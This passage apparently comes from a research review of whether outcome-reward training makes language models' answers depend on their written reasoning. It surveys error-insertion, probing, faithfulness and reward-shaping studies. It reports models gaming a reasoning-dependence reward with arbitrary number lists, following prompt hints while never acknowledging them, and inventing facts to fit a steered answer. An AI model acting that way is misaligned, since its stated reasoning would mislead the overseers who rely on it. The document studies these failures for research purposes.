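Jia and Mu also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. On the harder sets, its error propagation was much lower than the other two models', at 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it was 5.1%. They attribute the lower error propagation to reinforcement learning, which they suggest taught the model to check itself.

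But the distilled models learned by imitation. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek fine-tuned them on reasoning and answers written by the larger R1. R1 had gone through outcome training, so they may have inherited a habit of checking from its text. Their results therefore don't measure what outcome reward does to the model that receives it.

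The experiment also altered steps the model wrote after closing its thinking block. By then it had probably worked out the answer and could look back at it, so an error in the later summary was unlikely to spread. The model scored only 38.5% on GSM8K in this set-up, against about 85% in published tests, so it may not have been working normally.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the same model and seven others differently. They asked for an answer before any reasoning, then checked whether it changed after reasoning. Their questions mostly involved common sense, analysis and graduate-level science, and they chose mainly tasks on which earlier research had found that written reasoning brings little benefit. Distilled models changed their answers in 65% of cases on average, ordinary chat models in 25%, and models that had themselves been trained to reason with reinforcement learning in 24%.

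By this measure, distilled models depend heavily on their reasoning, but one of them looks nearly independent of it when measured by error propagation. The two results are compatible if the model worked out its answer in the thinking block, which only Lewis-Lim and colleagues examined. The distilled models were also less certain of the answer at the start, which again fits the idea that models follow their reasoning when they don't already have a firm answer.

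The 24% figure is weak evidence against the claim that outcome training makes answers depend more on the stated reasoning, because a capable model has little need to rely on its written reasoning in these tasks, and the three groups differed in much more than their training. When the models trained by reinforcement learning changed an answer, they were more likely than the chat models to change it to the correct one.

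The same study shows that whether a model relies on its reasoning is separate from whether it discloses there what influenced its answer. The experimenters added a hint to the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer rose as the model reasoned, though the model never acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the probability was high from the start and stayed high, even when the models credited the hint in their reasoning.

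### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

Experimenters can also look for an early answer inside the network. A separate project on Gemma-2-9B trained simple classifiers called probes to predict the model's final yes or no from its internal state just before it began to reason. The probes predicted well on three tasks, including judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They did less well on the fourth, logical deduction, where working the answer out in writing is more useful.

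A predictable answer might still come from the reasoning, just as a student who recognises a problem may still derive the solution. To test this, the project pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite answer while it wrote. This often changed the final answer. Under the strongest push, 34 of 69 responses about sport stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and 31 invented facts to fit the new conclusion. In one, the model described a bicycle kick as a common way to score in basketball. The intervention may also have disturbed the model's knowledge of sport, but that is unlikely to explain so many false facts that fit the new conclusion.

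Jia and Mu also used probes, and could predict with moderate success whether the model would follow an inserted error. But pushing the model's internal state in the corresponding direction had almost no effect, and their strongest method changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation. These results don't conflict with the other project's, because Jia and Mu were trying to change how the model treated an error, while the other project was changing the answer itself.

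A small course project in 2026 tried to influence answers by adding a misleading suggestion to the prompt. It compared GSM8K with multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense.

| Model | Answers changed on GSM8K | Answers changed on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 2.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0% | 40.8% |

These results suggest that a model working through a calculation is hard to mislead. But on GSM8K the model could check the suggested number by doing the calculation, which it couldn't do with a suggested option letter. The results therefore don't show whether the model was harder to mislead because it could check the suggestion or because the task needed reasoning. The project also tested only small models, with one kind of suggestion and one response per question.

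When a suggestion changed an answer to a multiple-choice question, Qwen and DeepSeek disclosed it about half the time, and Gemma did so in 1 of 489 cases. On GSM8K, suggestions changed only 13 answers across all three models, too few to show whether models disclose this influence more often when they need the reasoning to answer.

### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that inserting errors may change how the model works. They chose three-digit addition because GPT-OSS-20B might or might not need written steps for it. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 511, then 541, then 546. If someone changes the 511 to 611 in the second step, a model that relies on its text should write 641 next. Across five such steps, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied an altered sum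 about half the time.

To examine one step more closely, they first introduced the change inside the network instead of in the text. The model mostly followed the change when it entered in the middle layers. It mostly gave its original result when the change entered in the earliest layers, possibly because the remaining layers could detect the problem and compensate for it.

Next they recorded the model's attention patterns, meaning which earlier positions it drew on, while it solved other additions with no errors. When they forced it to use those patterns on the altered problems, it followed the change 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. As a control, they imposed attention patterns from other altered problems, and it followed the change 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase.

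An ordinary error test may therefore greatly underestimate how much a model uses a step when nobody has interfered with it. The 73.3% isn't a clean measurement of normal use either, because fixing the attention may also disable checks the model would normally make. The result also concerns only one step of one simple task, and the effects were weaker at most of the other steps tested.

Kang and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens on harder tasks, because each step is still fairly easy and a model can often detect a wrong one. If models detect tampering less often as the steps get harder, inserted errors would carry through to the answer more often, even if models' normal reliance on their reasoning stayed the same. Comparing tasks by inserting errors can't rule that out.

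## Whether rewarding correct answers is enough to create the dependence

To learn whether outcome reward makes a model's answers depend on its reasoning, researchers have to follow the model through training, ideally on a task known to need written steps. Comparing finished models can't show this. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analyze training mathematically for a simple puzzle and then train language models on a harder one. They derive how the reward changes a network's weights, whereas Wen and colleagues assume the link between reasoning and answer in their theorem.

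### Following the arrows

The model gets a shuffled list of arrows between numbered points. The arrows form two separate chains of equal length, and the model has to name the last point of the chain that contains a given starting point. For example:

2→6, 7→1, 3→7, 6→4, 1→5, 8→2. Start at 3.

The chains are 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4, so the answer is 5. The model writes one point at a time, and its response ends as soon as it writes the last point of either chain. The reward depends only on that last point, and is 1 if the point is 5 and 0 if it is 4.

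A person would write 7, 1, 5, while a model answering directly would have to write 5 straight away. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably answer directly for chains of every length. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and the widely believed but unproved conjecture that TC⁰ circuits can't solve every problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input. A model that could always answer this puzzle directly could also track a long series of rearrangements of five objects, which would contradict the conjecture. The same limit applies to a model that first writes any fixed number of steps. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail, and a large model could probably handle the example above in one pass.

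With written steps, a single layer is enough, because the model only has to find the arrow that leaves the current point and write the point it leads to. But there are much less efficient ways to earn full reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a model that usually steps backwards, occasionally forwards, and almost never changes chains. Starting from 3, it might write 7, 3, 7, 1, 7, 1, 5. It nearly always reaches the right end, and however many steps it takes, an outcome reward gives it the same score as a model that goes straight there.

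### Why easy examples matter

Two theorems describe what training does. In the first, some proportion c of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end of their chain. For chains of n points, training for a time at most proportional to n²/(cε²) is then enough to make each step the model writes follow an arrow forwards with probability at least 1 − ε, even from starting points further from the end than any in training. In the second, every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. The model's behaviour then barely changes unless training continues for a time that grows exponentially with n.

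A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose half of the model's steps follow the arrows forwards and the other half are jumps to an arbitrary point. After a jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. If it starts two steps from the correct end, it has a 25% chance of getting there without jumping, so it is right 62.5% of the time. If it starts 20 steps away, it avoids jumping about once in a million attempts, and its accuracy is almost exactly 50%.

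If a small update reduces the share of jumps from 50% to 49%, accuracy on the short problem rises by about half a percentage point. On the long problem, the model gets one more right answer in about four million attempts, which is far too few to learn from. But both problems require the same skill, so a model that learns it on short problems can use it on long ones.

The proof covers a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention, which is much simpler than a real language model. Only the attention weights change during training, and training uses exact average rewards instead of sampled responses. When training starts, the model treats all points alike, already prefers forward steps to backward ones, and sometimes switches chains. The first theorem also excludes examples of intermediate difficulty, which Ran-Milo and colleagues think is only a limitation of their proof technique.

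They dropped most of these assumptions in small experiments. With chains of 12 points, they trained a model only on examples that needed four steps or fewer. It then solved every test example, including those that needed 11 steps, by following the arrows. These models started from tiny random weights, so even the initial preference for forward steps may not be essential on a puzzle this simple.

A more important limitation is that the network in the proof chooses each new point using only the arrows and the last point it wrote. Once it has written something, it can't go back to the starting point and answer from the question, as a real transformer can. The theorem therefore shows that outcome reward can make a model follow its steps reliably when the only alternative is to guess, but not what happens when the model could also answer directly from the question.

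### The same effect in language models

For the language models, Ran-Milo and colleagues used systems of equations with 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1. A typical equation adds two variables, plus or minus 1, and sets a third to 0 if the result is even or 1 if it is odd. The equations appear in random order, and a problem is harder if a longer chain of equations leads to the variable in question.

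Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two general-purpose chat models with about 3 billion parameters each, were trained using GRPO. The reward depended on the final answer and the format of the response. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems.

| Problems used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All 15 levels of difficulty | 96.2% | 99.3% |
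| Easiest 10 levels | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Since every answer is 0 or 1, the models trained only on the hardest problems did little better than guessing. They still received rewards for lucky guesses, but they probably produced too few correct chains of reasoning for training to reinforce. Models trained without the hardest problems did far better on them.

Training Qwen on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8% accuracy on the hardest problems, while training it on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%, so the benefit didn't come just from variety. Very easy problems on their own weren't enough either.

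A similar pattern appeared in a model with 100 million parameters that had already learned from worked solutions to easier arithmetic problems. It solved 43% of the hardest problems at least once in 128 attempts after training on only those problems, and 85% after training on a mixture of difficulties.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also checked how the trained Qwen model reached its answers. They used problems in which the relevant equations formed a single chain, collected 100 correct solutions and asked GPT-5.1 to classify the method used in each. In 98 of them, the model traced the chain back from the target to a known value and then calculated forwards, as expected.

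This is good evidence that the model's correct answers came with a sensible procedure. But the researchers didn't alter any steps to see whether the answer changed, or train a model to answer the mixed problems directly. A chain of 14 simple equations is also short enough that the model might do some of the work inside its layers. The high accuracy makes it likely that the model used its written steps, but it doesn't show how many.

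### Dependence across 40 tasks

Most tasks have not been proven to need written steps. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems whose answers a program can check. They chose tasks that the model sometimes got right before training, and used GRPO on 20,000 examples for each task.

Their measure of reliance, which tracks the model's answer probabilities as the reasoning gets longer, is Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. If p_k is the probability of the model's eventual answer given the question and the first k of T reasoning tokens, then

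CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the probability is 0.10 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the rest, JS is about 0.43 in the first half (using natural logarithms) and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.22.

Sufficiency of Reasoning, or SR, is their counterpart to support. It compares GPT-4o mini's answers with and without the question q, given t′, the reasoning with the model's own answer removed:

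SR = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise

They average this over many responses. Using GPT-4.1 mini instead gave almost the same scores. SR can be low even when the answer follows from the reasoning. If the reasoning says to swap a matrix's rows and columns and then reverse each row, a reader who has the matrix can work out the answer, but a reader who sees only the reasoning can't.

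After training, CIR had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR had fallen on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Some of the reasoning had become almost empty. For Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the Qwen model wrote only that the player needed to solve the puzzle. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the same tasks, came to copy the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions.

So outcome reward does not generally make answers depend on the reasoning. A narrower claim is that it does so on tasks where the model needs its reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested this by training other copies of the model to answer directly. This is a better comparison than suddenly forbidding a model to reason, because the copies had plenty of practice at answering that way.

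On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were slightly less accurate than the copies, by 5.3 percentage points on average. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the models trained to reason were more accurate by 18 points. As the narrower claim predicts, answers depended on the reasoning mainly where writing it out made the model more accurate.

CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but had no clear relationship with CIR (0.17). A large gain in accuracy is only a rough sign that a task needs reasoning, since a model might improve by learning a shortcut instead.

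Tasks with higher CIR before training tended to have higher CIR afterwards (a correlation of 0.40), and the relationship was stronger for SR (0.62). This fits Biddulph's expectation that the outcome depends partly on how often a model already reasons usefully in writing.

The results also varied with the model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, both measures ended low on most tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter version, SR generally improved, but CIR still ended near zero on some tasks.

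On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. But an answer can depend on wrong reasoning. In the example Yu and colleagues give from the end of this training, the question asks for the area of a square region. The model describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which gives the correct area of 4.5.

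### The reported fall of 10 to 14 points

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) states that RLVR reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. It cites *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which compared published versions of two families of open models and scored each version by the percentage of its responses counted as faithful.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
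|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

The 10 to 14 point difference is between models that were only fine-tuned and models that were fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning. When MiMo's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the score fell by less than one point. The larger difference therefore describes two particular training sequences and shouldn't be taken as the effect of RLVR in general.

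It also doesn't measure whether models' answers normally follow from their reasoning. Han and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They put this argument at the start of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with its normal response. They counted only cases where the flawed argument reached a different conclusion from the model's own reasoning. A model was faithful on a problem if it met three conditions:

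- Its normal response was consistent from reasoning to answer.
- Its altered response was also consistent, or explicitly identified the flaw when it changed course.
- The inserted argument changed either the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

A model that silently ignores the flawed argument fails the second condition. Under the formula as written, a model that points out the flaw and returns to its original conclusion and answer also fails, because it doesn't meet the third condition. So a model can score well by following the flawed argument to a wrong answer, and learning to recover from errors can lower its score.

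Outcome reward favours this kind of recovery, as the experiments with inserted errors suggested. This may also explain why the average score across 12 reasoning models was 24% for programming and 28% for mathematics, but 70% for legal questions. Bad steps in mathematics are easier to detect and correct. Han and colleagues found comparatively few inconsistencies between reasoning and answer when no argument was inserted. The fall of 10 to 14 points is therefore decent evidence that these training sequences changed how models respond to a flawed argument, but weak evidence that their answers stopped following their own reasoning.

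Basu and Chakraborty drew the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They removed one sentence at a time from models' reasoning and asked for the answer again. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer about 88% of the time on both film reviews and grade-school mathematics, while most general-purpose models changed theirs less than 18% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning.

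This comparison has two problems. The DeepSeek models they classify as trained by reinforcement learning are distilled models, which learned by imitating R1. Grok-4's developer hadn't disclosed its training, so they classify it as not trained by reinforcement learning based on its behavior.

The o4-mini result on film reviews is also suspicious. When the model saw the review and only one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original verdict 1.6% of the time. Random guesses between the two possible verdicts, positive and negative, would have matched about half the time. Many of the replies probably contained no verdict that the scoring program could read, and these would have counted as changed answers.

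### Worked solutions before reinforcement learning

Reasoning might become empty because the model can do just as well without it, or because the model never learns to reason usefully about the task. Training copies of the model to answer directly can't distinguish between these explanations, because it compares direct answers with the reasoning the model learned, which may be much worse than the reasoning it could have learned.

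Yu and colleagues therefore chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, including small sudokus, rotating a matrix and counting the 1s in a binary number. They asked o3-mini to write worked solutions as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, leaving out the final answers, before running the same outcome training as before. These are the approximate final scores.

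| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Both measures rose during the outcome training that followed the fine-tuning. With worked solutions, the reward strengthened the link between the model's reasoning and its answer, whereas the same reward without them had left the model with vague reasoning that it hardly used.

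Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This suggests that the model could learn useful reasoning that training with outcome reward alone had not produced. If direct answers had been the best the model could do, learning to write better reasoning should have made little difference.

The earlier calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose following the reasoning gives the right answer 10% of the time and answering directly gives it 20% of the time. Outcome reward then favours ignoring the reasoning, and once the model ignores it, better reasoning doesn't increase the reward. If a few worked solutions raise the accuracy of following the reasoning to 35%, the reward favours following it, and better reasoning does increase the reward. Some of the gain in accuracy may reflect what the model learned about the tasks from o3-mini's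 solutions, especially when there were 512 of them. Two solutions can't have taught it much, but they still raised both measures.

A theory of what reinforcement learning does after ordinary next-token training helps explain why a few examples can matter so much. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) study parity, a task in which the model sees a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. Most training examples show only the answer, but some first show the running product after each number.

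The model quickly learns to calculate the running products. From the short examples it learns only to guess. By the end of this stage, it writes the steps about as often as the training examples did. It is right whenever it writes them and half the time when it doesn't. If p is the share of responses with steps, their share among the correct responses is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

If training then reinforces only correct responses, the share of correct responses that include steps becomes the new share among all responses. Starting from 5%, this share rises to about 10%, 17%, 30% and 46% over four rounds. Once it passes one third, the model writes the steps when it always picks the most probable next token.

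Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model trained with STaR, a method that trains a model on its own successful responses. In the proof, the reward depends on the steps as well as the answer. But they found the same pattern when they trained transformers with GRPO and rewarded only the final answer. When the rows had 50 numbers and a quarter of the examples included steps, accuracy rose rapidly from chance to 100%, and responses grew from 1 token to 50.

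A shallow transformer could in principle compute parity directly, but learning that from examples would take an impractical amount of training. A model can therefore need written steps even if its architecture allows the direct method, because that method is too hard to learn.

In these experiments, the worked examples created the link between steps and answer, and outcome reward made the model write the steps more often. When Tsilivis and colleagues began reinforcement learning too early, responses grew longer but the model sometimes failed to learn the task, presumably because its steps weren't yet reliable.

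They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. After brief GRPO training, it matched a model fine-tuned with a worked solution for every problem.

### Rewarding the dependence directly

Yu and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no worked solutions, which was to add one of their two measures to the reward:

reward = correctness + α × SR

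or

reward = correctness + β × CIR

A weight of 1 worked best for each measure. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone. But the added rewards couldn't teach the model how to do a task, so they didn't reliably improve accuracy where it had started near zero.

A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing any restatement of the question and recalculating the scores, and SR had still improved. CIR may be easier to game, because a model can raise it by delaying its answer. In one of their examples, a model trained with the CIR reward had to find how many swaps would make a short string of 0s and 1s alternate. It wrote two lists of about 20 apparently arbitrary numbers and then answered 557, which is impossible for such a short string.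 The answer might well depend on those lists, even though they don't explain it.

### What the reward can reinforce

These results are consistent with each other if the effect of outcome reward depends on the reasoning a model currently produces, not the best reasoning it could learn. On the hardest systems of equations, the models needed written steps to do better than chance, but they almost never wrote a correct chain, so the reward had few correct examples to reinforce. A model must therefore both need the reasoning and produce useful reasoning some of the time, which easy problems or a few worked solutions can make possible.

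Yu and colleagues taught the model good reasoning on only eight tasks and reported the combined results. On the other low-scoring tasks, it is unclear whether the model never found useful steps or could do just as well without them.

Easy examples could have the opposite effect in a stronger model, because it is most likely to answer those directly. A two-step problem can teach a small model to write its steps, but a model that does both steps in a single pass gains nothing by writing them. GPT-6 Astra can chain about four or five factual look-ups without writing anything. Easy examples would teach such a model to rely on its written steps only if they had too many steps for a single pass but few enough that it sometimes got every step right.

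## Correct answers reached without correct reasoning

An outcome reward can't tell a sound argument from a lucky guess, so it reinforces bad reasoning more often when the answer is easy to guess. In the theorem by Wen and colleagues, β is the probability of a right answer after incorrect reasoning. If a model that has reasoned badly simply guesses, β is 1/2 on a yes-or-no question, 1/4 on a question with four options and 1/1,000 on an AIME problem, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The share of right answers that come with incorrect reasoning is then

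(1 − p)β ÷ (pα + (1 − p)β)

The table uses the earlier values, in which the model reasons correctly 30% of the time (p = 0.3) and correct reasoning gives a right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9).

| Answer format | β | Right answers with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 56% |
| Four options | 0.25 | 39% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

On the yes-or-no question, more than half of the responses that training reinforces contain incorrect reasoning. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), developers training models on mathematics usually remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer itself.

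Open-ended questions protect only against guessing. A model can also make a mistake that doesn't affect the result, as in the solution that wrongly called the rhombus a square and still reached the correct answer, 480.

### Mathematics and choosing between two responses

Some tasks have only two possible answers. For example, developers often need a generative reward model, which reads two responses to the same request, critiques each and picks the better one. They use its choices to train other models. Wang and colleagues compared this task with mathematics. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each mathematical solution against a reference solution and measure how closely each critique matched one that a person had written about the same pair of responses.

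In mathematics, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. In the two-option task, the rate of correct verdicts with flawed critiques was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for the task. In one example, a model compared two explanations of the French Revolution, called both factually correct and preferred the one with the better structure. That was the right choice, but the human reviewer had made it because the other explanation contained historical errors.

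The critique in this example is wrong, but it supports its verdict, since a reader who believed it would choose the same response. So these figures measure how often outcome reward would reinforce incorrect reasoning, not whether the models' answers followed from their reasoning.

The gap between the two tasks is probably smaller than measured, because two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons, and a critique that gave a different good reason from the human reviewer's would count as flawed. The researchers checked their measure by hand, but on only 49 critiques. Gemini agreed with their labels 92% of the time when it compared the main points of the model's critique with those of the human's, and 73% when it judged the model's critique without seeing the human's. GPT-4o mini agreed only 27% of the time without the human critique. Several of the studies below use an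 AI judge, so their results depend heavily on the judge's quality.

The finding for mathematics also appears to conflict with that of Wen and colleagues, whose judge applied a stricter standard and rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of right answers on typical training questions. An open numerical answer makes a lucky guess unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that every step is right.

### Answers that contradict the reasoning

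Studies of models that answer questions about images and video report a different failure, in which the reasoning supports one option but the model chooses another. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to watch videos of people doing everyday tasks and choose each person's next action from a list. GRPO with an outcome reward raised accuracy from 38.4% to 52.3% in familiar kitchens, and from 31.3% to 46.7% on new tasks in new places. But GPT-4.1, used as a judge, rated the reasoning as adequately supporting the answer in only 57.9% of responses.

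In one video, the model's reasoning suggested moving the ball to the golf tee, and the model then correctly answered "hit ball with club".

Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO often makes answers less consistent with the reasoning. However, they don't give a consistency rate for the model before training, so the trained model's rate of 57.9% shows only that its answers were often inconsistent with its reasoning.

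Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, report figures from before and after GRPO training. They took a version of the same Qwen model that had already learned from worked solutions and trained it on 9,200 questions about images and videos. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer agreed with the reasoning.

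| | MathVista (visual mathematics) | MMVU (expert-level video questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before GRPO | 68.0% | 61.3% |
| Accuracy after GRPO | 70.4% | 60.8% |
| Consistency before GRPO | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Consistency after GRPO | 81.3% | 79.7% |

The drops in consistency are small, and accuracy on MMVU didn't rise. Human experts who checked 50 responses from each benchmark also found declines, from 88% to 82% on one and from 86% to 82% on the other, but these are differences of three responses and two responses.

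A second test gave the opposite result. Huang and colleagues kept the model's reasoning fixed, shuffled the answer options and asked for the answer again. If the reasoning supports an option, the model should pick that option wherever it appears. On MMVU, a set of video questions, the model did so 31.4% of the time before GRPO and 49.8% afterwards. The rate also rose on two other sets of video questions.

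On one of those sets, the rate before GRPO was 5.9%, far below chance. The researchers explain that the worked solutions often ended with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, the letter C belonged to a different option, but the model still chose C. The low score therefore came from the model following its text too literally rather than ignoring it.

In the third study, *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), four small models answered yes or no to whether an image persuasively conveyed a message such as "Make coffee at home". GPT-5 judged whether each answer could be derived from the model's reasoning, and its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human annotators' verdicts. The researchers also tested whether a model's decision depended on the evidence it cited, by editing the image to weaken that evidence and counting how often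 the model became less confident in its original answer.

| Average over four models | Untrained | After GRPO | Fine-tuned on worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer derivable from the reasoning | 90.3% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Less confident after the edit | 75.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

GRPO barely changed how often the models' answers agreed with their stated reasons, but it made the models less likely to lose confidence when the evidence they cited in the picture was edited. Edits unrelated to the reasoning lowered confidence 46% to 49% of the time, and after GRPO, edits to the cited evidence did so only slightly more often. This is closer to a failure of disclosure than of support, because the answers still agreed with the stated reasons, but those reasons were a poorer guide to what had influenced the models.

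These averages come from five training runs per model, and a single run could have been misleading. In one run, the Qwen model's consistency fell from 96.2% to 90.0% after GRPO, but the average over all five runs was 96.0% before and 96.2% after. The declines that Huang and colleagues found are smaller than the drop in that one run.

### Why the answers came apart

In the earlier calculation, outcome reward favours following the reasoning only if that is more accurate than answering directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive images, so that guessing scores 50%. Before training, Qwen scored 63.2% when it answered directly and 61.9% when it reasoned first. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, scored 65.2% and 56.9%. Fine-tuning on only the correct answers, without reasoning, raised Qwen to 74.6% and Phi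 to 73.7%, while GRPO with reasoning raised them to 70.8% and 67.5%.

The task therefore didn't need written reasoning, so outcome reward put little pressure on the models to use it. In the run where consistency fell, 21 of Qwen's answers didn't follow from its reasoning, and 17 of those were right. The answers could only be yes or no, so if the reasoning pointed the other way each time, it was right in only four of the 21 cases. The model got more answers right by departing from its reasoning, which an outcome reward would encourage.

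The training also differed from ordinary GRPO in that the reward updated the model only on its one-word answer, never directly on its reasoning. This suits a test of whether a model learns to follow its text, but it gives the text no chance to improve along with the answer. When the researchers rewarded the whole response, as ordinary GRPO does, both models were less accurate, and Phi came to call almost every image persuasive.

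It is less clear whether the video tasks needed written reasoning, because neither of the main comparisons includes a model trained to answer directly. Chen and colleagues say that GRPO mainly improved perception. In their attention maps, the trained model attended more thoroughly to the important parts of the video while it wrote, including objects that its reasoning never mentioned. If that is right, the written tokens gave the model more opportunities to attend to the video, and their content mattered less. This would be an example of the token-computation account outside arithmetic, although attention maps are only suggestive evidence of what a model uses.

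They also blame GRPO's penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Because the reasoning is much longer than the answer, it receives most of the penalty and stays close to what the untrained model would have written, while the answer is free to improve. In support of this explanation, simply removing the penalty raised consistency from 57.9% to 70.0% and improved accuracy at every level of difficulty.

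Huang and colleagues' results for Video-R1-7B are harder to reconcile with the claim that outcome reward favours following good reasoning. Other researchers had trained the model with a GRPO-style method. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer, so lucky guesses were a minor part of the problem. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the model could have gained about 16 percentage points by following its reasoning, but training on outcomes hadn't taught it to.

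Such a large gain probably wasn't available. It would have raised the model's accuracy from 63% to about 79%, above the 75.4% that Chen and colleagues list for GPT-4o on the same benchmark. In many cases, reasoning that was judged correct probably didn't single out the right option. But even if only a few points were available, the model's failure to gain them would need explaining. One possible cause is that when good reasoning ends in a wrong answer, GRPO makes both less likely.

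### Scoring a line of reasoning by several answers

In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) address that problem without judging the text. Their method, GRPO-MA, has the model write several answers after each piece of reasoning. The reasoning gets an advantage based on the average score of its answers, and each answer gets its own advantage. Good reasoning therefore keeps most of its credit when one of its answers is bad, and only that answer gets a low advantage.

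The method also makes lucky guesses less influential. Suppose a model reasons badly about a yes-or-no question and then guesses. With one answer, the bad reasoning gets full marks half the time. With four answers, it gets full marks only one time in 16 and usually averages close to 0.5. Reasoning that leads to the right answer 90% of the time usually averages close to 0.9.

The bad reasoning still gets half the full reward on average, so the method reduces the noise in the reward without changing its direction. Wang, Huang and colleagues show mathematically, using an approximation, that sampling more pieces of reasoning can't remove this noise, but sampling more answers for each piece reduces its variance in proportion to the number of answers.

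They also measured how much the score varies when the reasoning stays the same. On mathematics, the variance was 38.5% of the highest possible value, which is what a piece of reasoning would have if it led to the right answer about 89% or about 11% of the time. Part of this variance comes from the set-up, because on mathematics the model wrote an initial analysis before the branching point and further working after it.

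A 3-billion-parameter model trained with four pieces of reasoning and four answers for each did better across mathematics, programming and several visual tasks than with one answer for each. It also matched or slightly beat a version trained with 16 pieces of reasoning and one answer for each, with much less compute. These gains in accuracy and stability make it plausible that training credits reasoning more fairly, but they don't measure whether answers follow from the reasoning more often.

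### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

A more direct remedy is to pay the model for agreement. The bonus in *GRPO-CARE* uses a reference model, a copy of the model in training whose weights follow the original's slowly. The reference model reads the question, the video and the reasoning, and the program records the probability it gives to the answer. Only correct responses can earn the bonus, so the model has nothing to gain from reasoning consistently to a wrong answer. The reward is

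reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × accuracy × c

where c is 1 if the recorded probability is at least the average for the group's correct responses, less a margin of 0.01, and 0 otherwise. The program counts any probability above 0.95 as 0.95, so that the model doesn't chase extreme values.

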